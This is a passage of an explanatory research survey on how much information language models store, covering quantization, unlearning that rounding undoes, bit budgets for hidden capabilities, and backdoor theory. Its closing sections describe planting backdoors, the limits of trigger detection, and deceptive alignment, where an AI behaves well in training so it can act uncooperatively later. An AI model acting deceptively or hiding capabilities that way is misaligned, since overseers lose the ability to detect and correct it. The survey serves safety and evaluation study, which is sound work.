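Allen-Zhu and Li were right about 4 bits, where training at low precision preserved about seven times as much knowledge as rounding afterwards. But the 0.14 for GPTQ is much lower than the 0.7 Allen-Zhu and Li found. The two teams used different implementations of GPTQ and different models, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Starting from a finished 16-bit model doesn't help with ternary weights either. When the team that measured 0.14 converted one to ternary weights and kept training it, the model lost about 90% of its stored knowledge within 25 exposures.

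Under the standard schedule, larger models lost a greater share of their capacity when their weights were ternary. The smallest ternary model stored 36% as much as its 16-bit twin, and successively larger ones stored 24%, 9% and 6%. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, reflected little of this loss. It is 2 raised to the average codelength per token, so a perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 8 equally likely tokens. Up to 25 million parameters, ternary weights raised perplexity by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.6, while measured capacity fell by a factor of up to 11. At 50 million parameters, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.9, but capacity fell by a factor of 17.

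### Why the ternary models scored so badly

The ceiling of 1.58 bits per weight probably doesn't explain why small and large models lost different shares of their capacity. No ternary model came close to the ceiling, and it is the same at every size. The number of people in the data grew with the model, so a simple limit on each weight should have reduced capacity by the same share in small and large models.

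Paudel and Sheshappanavar also trained the 25-million-parameter ternary model on 371,000 people instead of 1.12 million. It stored about 9.7 million bits with the smaller dataset but only 4.2 million with the larger one, so the lower figure is not the limit of what the model can store.

Measurements during training showed that the larger ternary models first gained capacity and then lost most of it. The cause was the learning rate, which sets how large an adjustment each training step makes. The standard schedule gradually lowers it to a tenth of its peak. When ternary models that had not yet lost capacity were trained further at various fixed rates, all eight runs at between a fifth and two fifths of the peak rate collapsed within 410 exposures, while runs at or near the peak rate stayed stable. Returning a collapsed model to the peak rate for 250 exposures did not repair it. One of the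 three 16-bit models with 50 million parameters also collapsed, so low precision seems to make an existing weakness worse.

The changed schedule holds the learning rate at its peak for 90% of training and then lowers it quickly, passing through the dangerous range in about 23 exposures instead of 230. This raised ternary capacity by a factor of 2.7 at 25 million parameters and 4.3 at 50 million. At every size from 10 million parameters up, ternary models then stored about a quarter as much as 16-bit ones. Paudel and Sheshappanavar do not explain the remaining gap, so low precision may well reduce capacity even apart from the instability.

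The team traced the collapse to a single item, the month of birth. At this size, neither the ternary nor the 16-bit models learned people's birth months, although they partly learned other facts. In the ternary models, the output weights for the twelve month names kept growing, and the models became extremely confident in wrong months. Removing the month from the biographies prevented the collapse, as did making it predictable from the person's first name. When the team replaced the birth date with an unrelated tag that had twelve possible values, the low scores came back.

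How to read the 6% and 9% depends heavily on the scoring method, which subtracts bits when a model is confidently wrong. In one collapsed model, the correct month had an average codelength of 13.1 bits, compared with 3.6 for a plain guess, so the month subtracted 9.5 bits per person from the total for attributes. That outweighed everything the model held about the other attributes, and because the method does not let that total go below zero, the final score counted only names. Yet the model predicted names, birth years and cities about as well as models that had not collapsed. A second method, based on the one Morris and colleagues used, found no drop at 25 million parameters.

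Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge the collapse destroyed, but by their figures it seems to have destroyed very little at 25 million parameters. The figure of about a quarter is more reliable, because it comes from models that did not collapse and the second method gives nearly the same answer. For capacity accounting, this means that a measurement of K, the number of bits testers have identified, can fall by more than half while nearly all the facts are still in the weights.

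### Fewer bits as fewer parameters

Before these experiments, the standard way to think about precision came from Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*. They trained 465 language models at different precisions and found that lowering the precision of the weights raised the loss about as much as removing some of the parameters. A model with N parameters of P bits each behaves like a 16-bit model with

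N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

parameters, where γ measures how sensitive the weights are. The fitted value of γ was 2.67, along with a small offset, given in an appendix, that multiplies the exponential term by about 1.35.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar note that, with the offset, the formula predicts their ternary result under the changed schedule. It comes close at their other precisions too:

| Bits per weight | Effective parameters, predicted | Capacity kept at 25 million parameters, measured |
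|---|---|---|
| 8 | 93% | 98% |
| 4 | 70% | 71% |
| 3 | 56% | 52% |
| 1.58 | 25% | 24% |

Some of this agreement must be luck, because Kumar and colleagues fitted the formula to loss on web text, warned that their constants would not carry over to other set-ups, and trained no models below 3 bits. Still, the agreement suggests that capacity shrinks gradually and predictably when low-precision training is stable.

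Rounding after training follows a different formula. The added loss is roughly proportional to

D^0.51 / N^0.34 × e^(−P/0.59)

where D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, each bit removed multiplies the damage by about 5.4, and training on ten times as much data multiplies it by 3.2. At low enough precision, further training eventually makes the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more data packs more information into its weights, so the same rounding error destroys more.

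Later work found that the damage from rounding depends on the training schedule as well as the amount of data. Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe a 2026 study by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues in which the damage rose sharply once the learning rate started to fall, even though the unrounded model was still improving. Singh and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and colleagues that fitted separate laws for different abilities across 293 quantized models. It found that precision mainly limited reasoning, while memorization depended most on how much sample text the rounding method used for calibration. A single effective parameter count predicts average loss, but testers usually want to know about a particular ability or fact.

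### Memorized passages at 4 bits

Sasi (2026), in *Bits and Memories*, measured how rounding affects a model's ability to recite memorized text. The experiment used three Pythia models and published lists of 64-token training passages that each had memorized. Sasi gave the models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they produced the next 32 exactly. Sasi also measured perplexity on other text at each precision, to distinguish forgetting a passage from general damage to the model.

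Let m be the share of recited passages that survives rounding, and let c be the original perplexity divided by the perplexity after rounding, as a rough measure of the capability that survives. The selectivity ratio is

s = log m / log c

which is another way of writing m = c^s. If s is 1, memorized text and capability decline together. If it is above 1, memorized text declines faster.

| Parameters | Passages kept at 8 bits | Passages kept at 4 bits | Capability kept at 4 bits | Selectivity at 4 bits |
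|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 97% | 39% | 71% | 2.7 |
| 410 million | 97% | 27% | 58% | 2.4 |
| 1 billion | 99.5% | 72% | 96% | 8.0 |

Quantizing to 8 bits removes almost nothing. At 4 bits, the largest model still recites 72% of the passages it could recite before quantization and keeps about 96% of its capability. Sasi concludes that quantization removes memorized text faster than capability but can't serve as a privacy protection.

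The selectivity of 8 comes partly from the strictness of the test, which counts one wrong token in 32 as a complete failure. If rounding gave each token an independent 1% chance of going wrong, about 72% of passages would survive, the same share as in the 1-billion-parameter model. Perplexity is an average and has no such threshold. A model that fails the test may therefore still hold most of the passage. Sasi suggests that recitation depends on finely tuned weights that rounding easily disturbs. This would fit the finding by Merullo and colleagues that removing certain components of the weights disrupts recitation more than reasoning.

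Sasi also writes that the surviving share grows with model size, but it fell from 39% to 27% before rising to 72%, and three models from one family can't establish a trend. The number format also made a large difference. The 1-billion-parameter model kept 72% of its passages with one 4-bit format and 55% with another. This experiment doesn't measure whether large models keep most of their memorized text at 4 bits, though it's reasonable to expect that they do.

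If a behaviour survives rounding to 4 bits, the information it needs fits in the rounded file. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that file holds at most 28 billion bits, plus a little for the grid spacings, so the behaviour needs far less than the original file's 112 billion. A developer who releases only the 4-bit version can use the lower figure as a guaranteed limit on all the information in it. That limit doesn't apply to the original model, which may also hold information that rounding destroyed.

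### An uneven loss

The evidence doesn't support relying on heavy rounding to remove rarely used material, including hidden capabilities.

Singh and colleagues tested 27 models available for download in quantized form, with 350 million to 14 billion parameters. They asked each model to use 429 rare English words in sentences and, separately, to define them. When quantized to about 2.6 bits per weight, the models with fewer than 2 billion parameters gave 20% to 67% fewer correct definitions, but typically lost much less of their ability to include the words in sentences. One of them correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song before quantization. Afterwards it replied that "dirge" was not a recognized English word, yet it wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". Most models above about 3 billion parameters kept their definitions.

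Perplexity is again a poor guide to which items are missing. Rounding raised the perplexity of two models by almost the same amount, 44.7% and 47.6%, but the first lost 3.6% of its definitions and the second lost 43.6%. Even two quantized versions of the same model from different suppliers gave different results.

Rarity doesn't reliably predict what compression damages either. Among Singh and colleagues' small models, the rarest words usually suffered most. But they cite a study by Wu and colleagues of three models with 8 billion to 9 billion parameters, in which compression hurt performance more on questions about popular people and things than on questions about obscure ones. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested factual recall in three models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters at 4 and 8 bits. Recall sometimes improved, and the losses were mostly modest.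 They were worst for the kinds of fact that the original model already recalled unreliably. When a question required two facts in a row, quantization reduced recall of the first by as much as 30%, but of the second by only about 4% on average.

Quantization removes information unevenly, so a model can lose much of its measured capacity and still keep the one fact a developer wanted to remove. For the same reason, if testers find no trace of a capability in a 3-bit copy, the 16-bit original may still have it.

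### Unlearned knowledge that returns

Rounding can also bring back knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. A common method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, making the model less likely to predict it. Gradient ascent alone can ruin the model, so developers usually add a constraint to preserve its performance on other data.

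Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested several such methods on BBC news articles and the *Harry Potter* novels. Averaged over the methods with a constraint, unlearned models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. One of the clearest cases involved the novels. The scores below measure how closely a model's continuation matches the original text, out of 100:

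| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| After gradient ascent with a constraint | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |

At full precision, the unlearned model behaves as if it had never been trained on the novels. At 4 bits, it reproduces them nearly as well as the original model does at 4 bits. Rounding doesn't improve the model that never trained on the novels, so the unlearned model must already have contained the text before rounding.

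Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the spacing of the grid. Developers keep weight changes small during unlearning to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. At 4 bits the grid points are 25 apart, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 9, both values round to 0 and the change is lost. At 8 bits the points are only about 1.6 apart, so 3 and 9 round to different values and the change survives. Consistent with this, rounding to 8 bits brought back almost none of the unlearned knowledge. At 4 bits, GPTQ and another method that uses sample text to reduce rounding errors preserved the unlearning no better than simple rounding.

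If small changes are the problem, larger ones should help. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the network most relevant to the unwanted text. In the *Harry Potter* case, this lowered the score at 4 bits from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also lowered the score on related material the model was supposed to keep, from 51.3 to 35.5.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, confirm the problem but explain it differently. They argue that unlearning leaves a model at a point where the loss on the unwanted text changes steeply in many directions, so even a small disturbance to the weights undoes the forgetting. Both explanations could be true. The grid explanation has the advantage of predicting that the unlearned model, once rounded, will be close to the rounded original,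 as it was in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests.

Their remedy is to round a small number of the most sensitive weights during unlearning and to update only some of the layers. On questions about the news articles, one unlearned model scored 50.9 after rounding to 4 bits without the remedy and 33.0 with it. A model that had never trained on the articles scored 36.0. The remedy again removed some useful knowledge, and the score on retained material fell from 45.8 to 38.9. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports another method whose effects mostly survive rounding. At 4 bits, the model's score for reciting the news articles rose by less than 5 points, and its scores on the novels did not rise. The failure therefore depends on the unlearning method, and developers can at least reduce it.

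Testers can check whether unlearning has worked by rounding the model to 4 bits and repeating the test, which requires no special prompts or further training. A large rise in the score shows that the knowledge was still in the weights. A rise of two or three points means little, since even the model that never saw the news articles gained 2.9 points on questions about them. If the score doesn't rise, the knowledge may be gone, or the unlearning may have moved the weights far enough to keep it hidden even after rounding.

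## An information budget for a whole language model

Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. Anyone can download the weights, so it is a convenient example for a full capacity calculation. Its capacity is 16 billion bits at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, or 28.8 billion bits at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured.

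Both figures are tiny compared with the amount of information in the training data. A good language model can compress English to roughly one bit per character, and a token is about four characters, so 15 trillion tokens contain about 60 trillion bits. The model has room for only one bit per 520 to 940 tokens, so training must have discarded nearly everything specific to particular pages.

### Looking for one manual

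Suppose a tester wants to know whether the model contains a certain technical manual. The manual has 100 pages of 2,500 characters each, so it takes up 250,000 bits at one bit per character.

| Quantity | Billions of bits | Equivalent in manuals |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 28.8 | 115,200 |
| Capacity at 2 bits per parameter | 16 | 64,000 |
| Difference between the two | 12.8 | 51,200 |
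| An uncertainty of 0.1 bits per parameter | 0.8 | 3,200 |
| The manual | 0.00025 | 1 |

To detect the manual by subtraction, the tester would have to know the model's capacity to within about 0.00003 bits per parameter. No experiment comes close to that precision. Morris and colleagues measured values from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter in models that differed only in size and shape. The tester would also have to account for everything else the model stores with the same precision.

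The manual may well need fewer than 250,000 bits. That figure covers storing the exact wording, which a user of the manual doesn't need. A model that has already learned most of the relevant engineering from textbooks would only have to store what is new.

### Where the bound does bite

Subtraction works much better on very small models. A model with 10,000 parameters of 16 bits each can hold at most 160,000 bits, so it can't contain the manual, however its developer trained it. With 100,000 parameters, the guaranteed limit is 1.6 million bits, enough for six manuals, but at the measured rates the capacity is only 200,000 to 360,000 bits. The manual would take up most of that capacity or not fit at all. If such a model is good at something unrelated, a tester can be fairly confident that it doesn't contain the manual.

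The bound also applies to large sets of random data. A random 256-bit encryption key takes 256 bits to store, even if other keys are already stored. At 16 bits per weight, the file for Llama 3.1 8B takes up 128 billion bits, so it can hold at most 500 million keys, and at the measured rates it would hold 63 million to 113 million. A tester can therefore rule out a complete list of a billion keys without running the model, but can't rule out any single key this way. This reasoning assumes that the keys are random, since a program that generates a billion keys from a short seed takes up very little space.

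By the same reasoning, if the training text amounts to 60 trillion bits, the model can contain at most about 1/470 of it word for word.

### A smaller file with the same contents

Lossless compression lowers the guaranteed limit without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues used DFloat11, their format for compressing exponents, to shrink an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model based on Llama 3.1 8B from 16.06 to 11.23 gigabytes. The weights therefore contain at most about 90 billion bits of information, plus the few needed for the decompression program.

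Rounding the weights to 8 bits would lower the limit to 64 billion bits, but only for the rounded copy, which may perform worse than the original. Zhang and colleagues cite tests in which one 8-bit method lowered a small reasoning model's average score from 48.8% to 44.3%.

A limit of 90 billion bits still leaves room for about 359,000 manuals, and further compression of this kind won't lower it much. The sign and finer digits hardly compress, so any method that codes the weights one at a time will stop at about 8 + 2.6 = 10.6 bits per weight, or 85 billion bits. A compressor would have to find patterns across the weights to reach 16 or 28.8 billion. As the comparison with random weights showed, most of the remaining bits may have nothing to do with what the model has learned.

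### Why a count of features is not a count of bits

Researchers who study the inside of models often count features instead. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). A feature is a property of the text, such as being written in French, that the layer represents as a direction in the space of all such lists. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) split the hypothesis that layers represent features this way into two claims. The first is that the layer stores features by adding up their directions, and the second is that a later part of the network can read each feature back with a weighted sum.

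Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. If any method of reading them back is allowed, a list of about k × log(m/k) numbers is long enough, leaving out constant factors. For reading by weighted sums, Garg and colleagues prove that the length d must be at least about

(k² / log k) × log(m/k)

and that about k² × log m is enough. Reading features in this simple way is therefore expensive when many are active, since doubling k requires a list nearly four times as long. But d grows only with the logarithm of m, so for a fixed k the number of features can grow exponentially with the length of the list.

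The features describe the text the model is currently reading, so they don't show that it has an exponential amount of room to hide things in. If ten out of a million features are active, specifying which ten takes about 178 bits. The layer produces a new list of active features for the next token.

The weights store what the model has learned, and they determine when each feature becomes active and what effect it has. The counting argument applies to them too. If each of m features could follow either of two rules, independently of the others, the weights would need at least 2^m possible settings, which takes m bits. Llama 3.1 8B therefore can't have more than 128 billion features with independently learned rules, no matter how many directions would fit in a layer. This limit can't be converted into an amount of stored knowledge, because one feature may connect to a single fact and another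 to a whole language.

### Measuring what a model knows

The subtraction also requires K, the information that testers have already found. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which Bojie Li of Pine AI first published in April 2026 and has since revised, is a large attempt to measure the knowledge stored in models. Li wanted to estimate the sizes of closed models, whose developers don't publish parameter counts. A model needs enough parameters to store the facts it can recall, so a model that can recall a greater number of obscure facts is probably larger.

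The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones, because a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned. Another 557 come from Wikidata, and many ask when a university, journal or bridge was founded. A further 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one real paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. Li added 97 more to balance the tiers, and left out questions whose answers a model could work out by rule.

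Li then sorted the questions using six "landmark" models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question's tier depends on the weakest landmark that answers it correctly. If a stronger landmark failed a question that a weaker one had answered, Li assumed the question was ambiguous and dropped it.

A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers. Li tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a straight line to their scores against the logarithm of their size. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points. The estimated size of a closed model is the size at which the line reaches that model's score.

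Bojie Li tested the line by leaving out each open model in turn, refitting the line and predicting the missing model's size. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.48, and 86% were within a factor of 3. The 90% prediction interval spans a factor of about 3.2 in each direction. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 82.6%, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion. Li warns that the real uncertainty is greater for models of this size, because very few of the open models have a trillion parameters or more.

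The first version estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters. Two independent critics found that the code didn't match the paper. The scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, and the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. Small models guess a lot, so this raised their scores, flattened the line and pushed up the estimates for the strongest models. The critics also found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. After correcting both problems, they estimated about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, but they didn't trust that figure either. Li accepted the criticism and said the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version doesn't penalize wrong answers, removes 89 doubtful questions and gives intervals for its estimates.

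### What the error does to the remainder

The test directly checks very little information. Bojie Li estimates that a founding year carries about 9 bits, since there are roughly 500 plausible years. If every answer carried that much, the 1,311 remaining questions would cover about 12,000 bits, less than a twentieth of the manual and less than a millionth of the capacity of Llama 3.1 8B. The rest of any estimate of K has to be extrapolated.

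A small error in the score causes a large error in that extrapolation. Ten times as many parameters add only 15.9 points, so one extra point, or about 13 more correct answers, raises the estimated size by about 16%. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that increase is 2.5 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter, the equivalent of 10,000 manuals. The prediction interval around 8 billion parameters runs from 2.5 billion to 25.6 billion parameters, or from 5 billion to 51 billion bits. If K could be three times the capacity or a third of it, a tester learns nothing about the remainder by subtracting K from C.

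A tester can't reliably measure the hidden information in an open model by comparing its score with its known size. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters but scores like a model with 18 billion, so counting the shortfall as hidden information gives 182 billion bits. But Nvidia's Nemotron-70B scores like a model with 490 billion parameters, and the same method gives minus 840 billion bits, which is impossible. Bojie Li suggests that the training each developer does after the main run explains both cases, and that Scout has probably learned to refuse questions when it is unsure. The comparison can't be made for a closed model, because the estimate of its size comes from the score itself.

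Refusals are a serious problem for anyone looking for hidden knowledge, because the test scores them as ignorance. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On one of the harder tiers, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one declined 85%. Taken literally, the scores imply that the newer model is about 23 times smaller. Bojie Li treats the estimates for such models as lower limits, and notes that there is no direct way to measure whether a model has stored the facts it declines to give. Reasoning before answering also affects the estimates. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points, which made its estimated size twelve times larger even though the weights were the same.

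The questions also cover only public facts, so a developer could repeat a private manual hundreds of times in training without changing the model's score on any of them. Among public facts, models knew the founding years of academic journals better than the journals' prominence would suggest, and the founding years of towns much worse. The likely reason is again how often the training text mentions each fact.

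### Counting procedures in bits

Even a complete list of the facts in a model would leave out its procedures. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes a method that would measure both in bits. The method scores an explanation of a network's behaviour by adding the number of free choices in the explanation to the surprise that remains given that explanation.

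ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with 8 inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations. With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so knowing that the last gate is an OR makes the outputs less surprising. Stating this fact takes 1 bit, and the explanation and remaining surprise then total about 107 bits. A better explanation is that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other half. Specifying this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise, because either a statement or its negation is always true.

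One could also just list the circuit. It has 15 gates, each either AND or OR, and 30 places where a NOT could go, so the list takes 45 bits. Running the listed circuit accounts for every output. This illustrates what some alignment researchers have tentatively suggested, that explaining the performance of an n-bit model should never take more than about n bits. For Llama 3.1 8B, that limit would be roughly 90 billion bits, the size of its losslessly compressed weights.

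For memorized facts, ARC accepts a lookup table as the explanation if no shorter one exists. For a procedure such as multiplication, a description of the steps would be far shorter than a table of the answers. So in principle, K could be the length of the best explanation of everything testers have seen the model do, including both facts and procedures.

Knowing that a short explanation exists doesn't help anyone find it. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that perform tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. At 32 bits each, 1,500 parameters take up 48,000 bits, less than a fifth of the manual. ARC studied three of these models closely and fully understands only the smallest. An explanation of a model's test performance can also leave out anything that doesn't affect that performance, which would include a hidden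 capability.

### For and against subtracting

Capacity accounting remains attractive because its upper limit comes from the size of the model's file, which stays the same even if developers train the model to refuse questions or answer them badly on purpose. Most other ways of looking for hidden capabilities depend on the model's behaviour or on a tester's ability to interpret its internal state.

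The number of facts that an ordinary model of a given size stores also seems to be stable. Bojie Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, newer models scored only 0.13 percentage points higher per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. This result also held up in the critics' tests. A tester can therefore reasonably doubt that some developer has quietly found a way to store ten times as many facts in a model of the same size. This makes claims about bulk storage easy to check. For example, a tester needs no experiment to reject the claim that an 8-billion-parameter model contains a terabyte of random records.

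In the same comparison, models of a given size improved by about 2 percentage points per month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Developers got much better reasoning from the same number of parameters, so the number of bits left over puts no useful limit on which procedures a model could have learned.

The information in facts is also hard to measure, because facts share structure. A founding year carries 9 bits if the model has learned only the plausible range, but 3.3 bits if it has also learned that the university belongs to a group founded in the 1960s. Counting a billion such facts at 9 bits each would overstate K by 5.7 billion bits and understate the remainder. Redundant facts cause the opposite error in the experiments by Lu and colleagues, where models used more capacity than the facts required. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

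Finally, a model can look things up. If a closed model searched the web during Bojie Li's test, it would seem to have stored facts that aren't in its weights. Li thinks this is unlikely, because no model got more than about 28% of the hardest tier right. Looking things up matters more for what a model can do than for Li's test. An agent with internet access only needs to store a way to find the manual. A web address of 50 characters takes at most 400 bits, about 600 times fewer than the manual. A user could also paste the whole manual into the prompt. The model then needs only the skill to follow it.

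## Whether spare capacity decides if a backdoor can exist

A backdoor takes up capacity, so a model with none to spare can't contain one. Manoj and Blum (2021) proved a version of this for simple classifiers in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They also proved the converse for these classifiers, that any spare capacity of the right kind lets an attacker plant a backdoor through the training data.

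### Room beyond the task

The classifiers sort inputs into two groups, such as spam and ordinary email. An attacker adds a small mark to some spam, labels it "not spam" and puts it in the training data. The attack succeeds if the trained filter still sorts unmarked email correctly but lets marked spam through.

Manoj and Blum use memorization capacity to measure how much freedom a task leaves. It is the largest number of separate groups of inputs that can be labeled in any combination by classifiers that training could produce and that still give the right answer on ordinary data with probability 1. A capacity of k allows 2^k combinations, or k bits of free choice. It therefore closely resembles the remainder C − K in the accounting argument, worked out exactly for one task.

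Suppose a linear classifier, which like the perceptron decides by a weighted sum, reads 1,000 numbers about each email, and 100 of them are zero in all ordinary email. The weights on those 100 numbers don't affect decisions about ordinary email, so they are free to take any value, and the memorization capacity is at least 100. If a mark makes one of those numbers non-zero, a large enough weight on it outweighs everything else in the email. In general, if the data vary in only s of d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s.

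In the two theorems, capacity counts only groups of inputs that the attacker's marks can produce. If this capacity is at least 1, a successful attack exists, and with a capacity of k the attacker can plant k backdoors at once. If it is zero, no attack of this kind can succeed.

Spare capacity can be zero. Suppose the inputs are spread throughout a convex region of the plane, and the classifier must be a straight line through a fixed point. Any line that classifies part of the region differently from the correct line does so across a whole wedge, and some ordinary data will fall in that wedge. So no such classifier can be right on all ordinary data and wrong anywhere else.

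Data that cover every possible input don't guarantee this. In another of Manoj and Blum's examples, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the classifier may switch its answer up to d times along that range. If the task needs only s switches, the capacity is at least half of d − s, rounded down, because two spare switches are enough to single out one exact number, which has probability zero of appearing in ordinary data. A classifier allowed 13 switches on a task that needs 3 therefore has room for at least five backdoors.

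The theorems assume that some available classifier is perfectly correct, that neither label is very rare, that a mark can't change the true label of an ordinary input, and that the learner picks whichever classifier makes the fewest errors on its training data. Manoj and Blum show that a stricter learner can reveal that something is wrong with the data. If a linear learner requires a wide gap between the two groups, and the marks are small, then enough poisoned examples make a perfect fit impossible.

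For a language model, a capacity of zero would mean that all settings of the weights that handle ordinary text correctly also give the same outputs as each other on all other text. No large network is close to zero capacity. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10^25 sequences of five tokens, and the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 8B can contain at most one in 2 trillion of them. The training data leave open how the model responds to nearly all the others. Transformers can also memorize random strings, as Morris and colleagues found, so they can attach arbitrary continuations to meaningless text. The theorem that excludes backdoors is correct but never applies to models of this size.

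### VC dimension and the rarity of the trigger

Since capacity can't rule out a backdoor in a large model, a defender might try to detect when it is triggered. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) works out when a defender can recognize an input that triggers a backdoor. The answer depends on another measure of capacity, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension.

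A class of functions shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling the inputs yes or no, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. For example, a straight line can separate three points in a plane in all 8 possible ways if the points aren't in a row, but no set of four points allows all 16. The VC dimension of straight lines in a plane is therefore 3. Manoj and Blum prove that memorization capacity never exceeds the VC dimension.

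In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved that the VC dimension of a common type of network with W weights in L layers can grow as fast as W × L × log W. For 8 billion weights in 32 layers, that is trillions, ignoring constant factors. But their construction, like the one by Kajitsuka and Sato, stores many labels in the digits of a single weight. At limited precision, the counting argument gives a lower ceiling. Shattering m inputs takes 2^m different functions, so the VC dimension can't exceed the number of bits in the model's file, which is 128 billion for Llama 3.1 8B. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* puts the VC dimension of a neural network close to its number of parameters.

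Christiano and colleagues define defence through a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from the ordinary inputs gives the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

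The defender sees the full description of the function. With unlimited computing time, the highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Guessing alone achieves ½. The defender's chance of winning approaches certainty exactly when ε is small compared with 1/VC, so a rarer trigger makes defence easier.

The defender can train a new model on examples labelled by the suspect function. If the sample is small compared with 1/ε, it probably contains no input on which f and f* differ, so the new model learns the original behaviour. After m examples, the new model's chance of error on a new input is at most about VC/m, so the sample must also be large compared with the VC dimension. To check an input, the defender trains several models on fresh samples, takes their majority vote on that input and flags it if the vote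 disagrees with the suspect function.

Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. The strategy in the proof uses samples of about 200,000 examples, and with enough votes it fails at most about 1.5% of the time. If the backdoor changes one input in 1,000, the attacker can choose 1,000 inputs that the class shatters, make them all equally likely and flip the answer on one. Every labelling of these inputs belongs to the class, so the flipped answer looks no more unusual than any other.

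The random trigger is essential because an attacker who could choose both functions after seeing it could swap the original and the backdoored function. Christiano and colleagues give the example of functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 elsewhere. This class has a VC dimension of only 1, yet the defender could do no better than guess at random if the attacker saw the trigger before choosing both functions.

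A trigger that appears with probability 2^−b carries b bits. The ceiling on Llama 3.1 8B's VC dimension is 128 billion, or about 2^37, so it guarantees a defence only if the trigger carries well over 37 bits. Five random tokens carry 85 bits, which is easily enough. An ordinary word that appears in one input in a thousand carries only 10 bits, so the theorem does not guarantee a defence against it.

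ARC studies this game because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. If the situations that trigger the bad behaviour were common compared with 1/VC, training would include them often enough to correct it. ARC therefore considers it reasonable to assume that they are rare, in which case the theorem implies that a defence exists in principle.

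However, ARC doubts that this defence would work. A deceptive model's trigger would depend on the model's reasoning about whether it was in training, so it is unrealistic to treat the trigger as randomly chosen. A new model trained from scratch might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first.

### Defenders with limited computing time

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, so it is useless on large inputs. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider defenders that run in polynomial time, meaning that their computing time grows only as a fixed power of the input's length. If a class of functions can be learned in polynomial time, it can also be defended in polynomial time, because the defender can use the same strategy with a faster learner.

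Under certain cryptographic assumptions, defence is impossible in polynomial time for some richer classes, including logic circuits of polynomial size. An attacker can change a circuit's answer on a single input, the trigger, so that no polynomial-time defender who sees the complete circuit and an input can tell whether that input is the trigger noticeably better than by guessing. The defender has all the information needed to spot the trigger but not enough time to use it. By the capacity condition alone, this would be an easy case, because the trigger is as rare as it can be.

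ARC notes that such circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, but thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. Ordinary networks are already hard to interpret without that precision. Records of the training might help a defender, since one who had the secret key used to build the backdoored circuit could easily detect the trigger.

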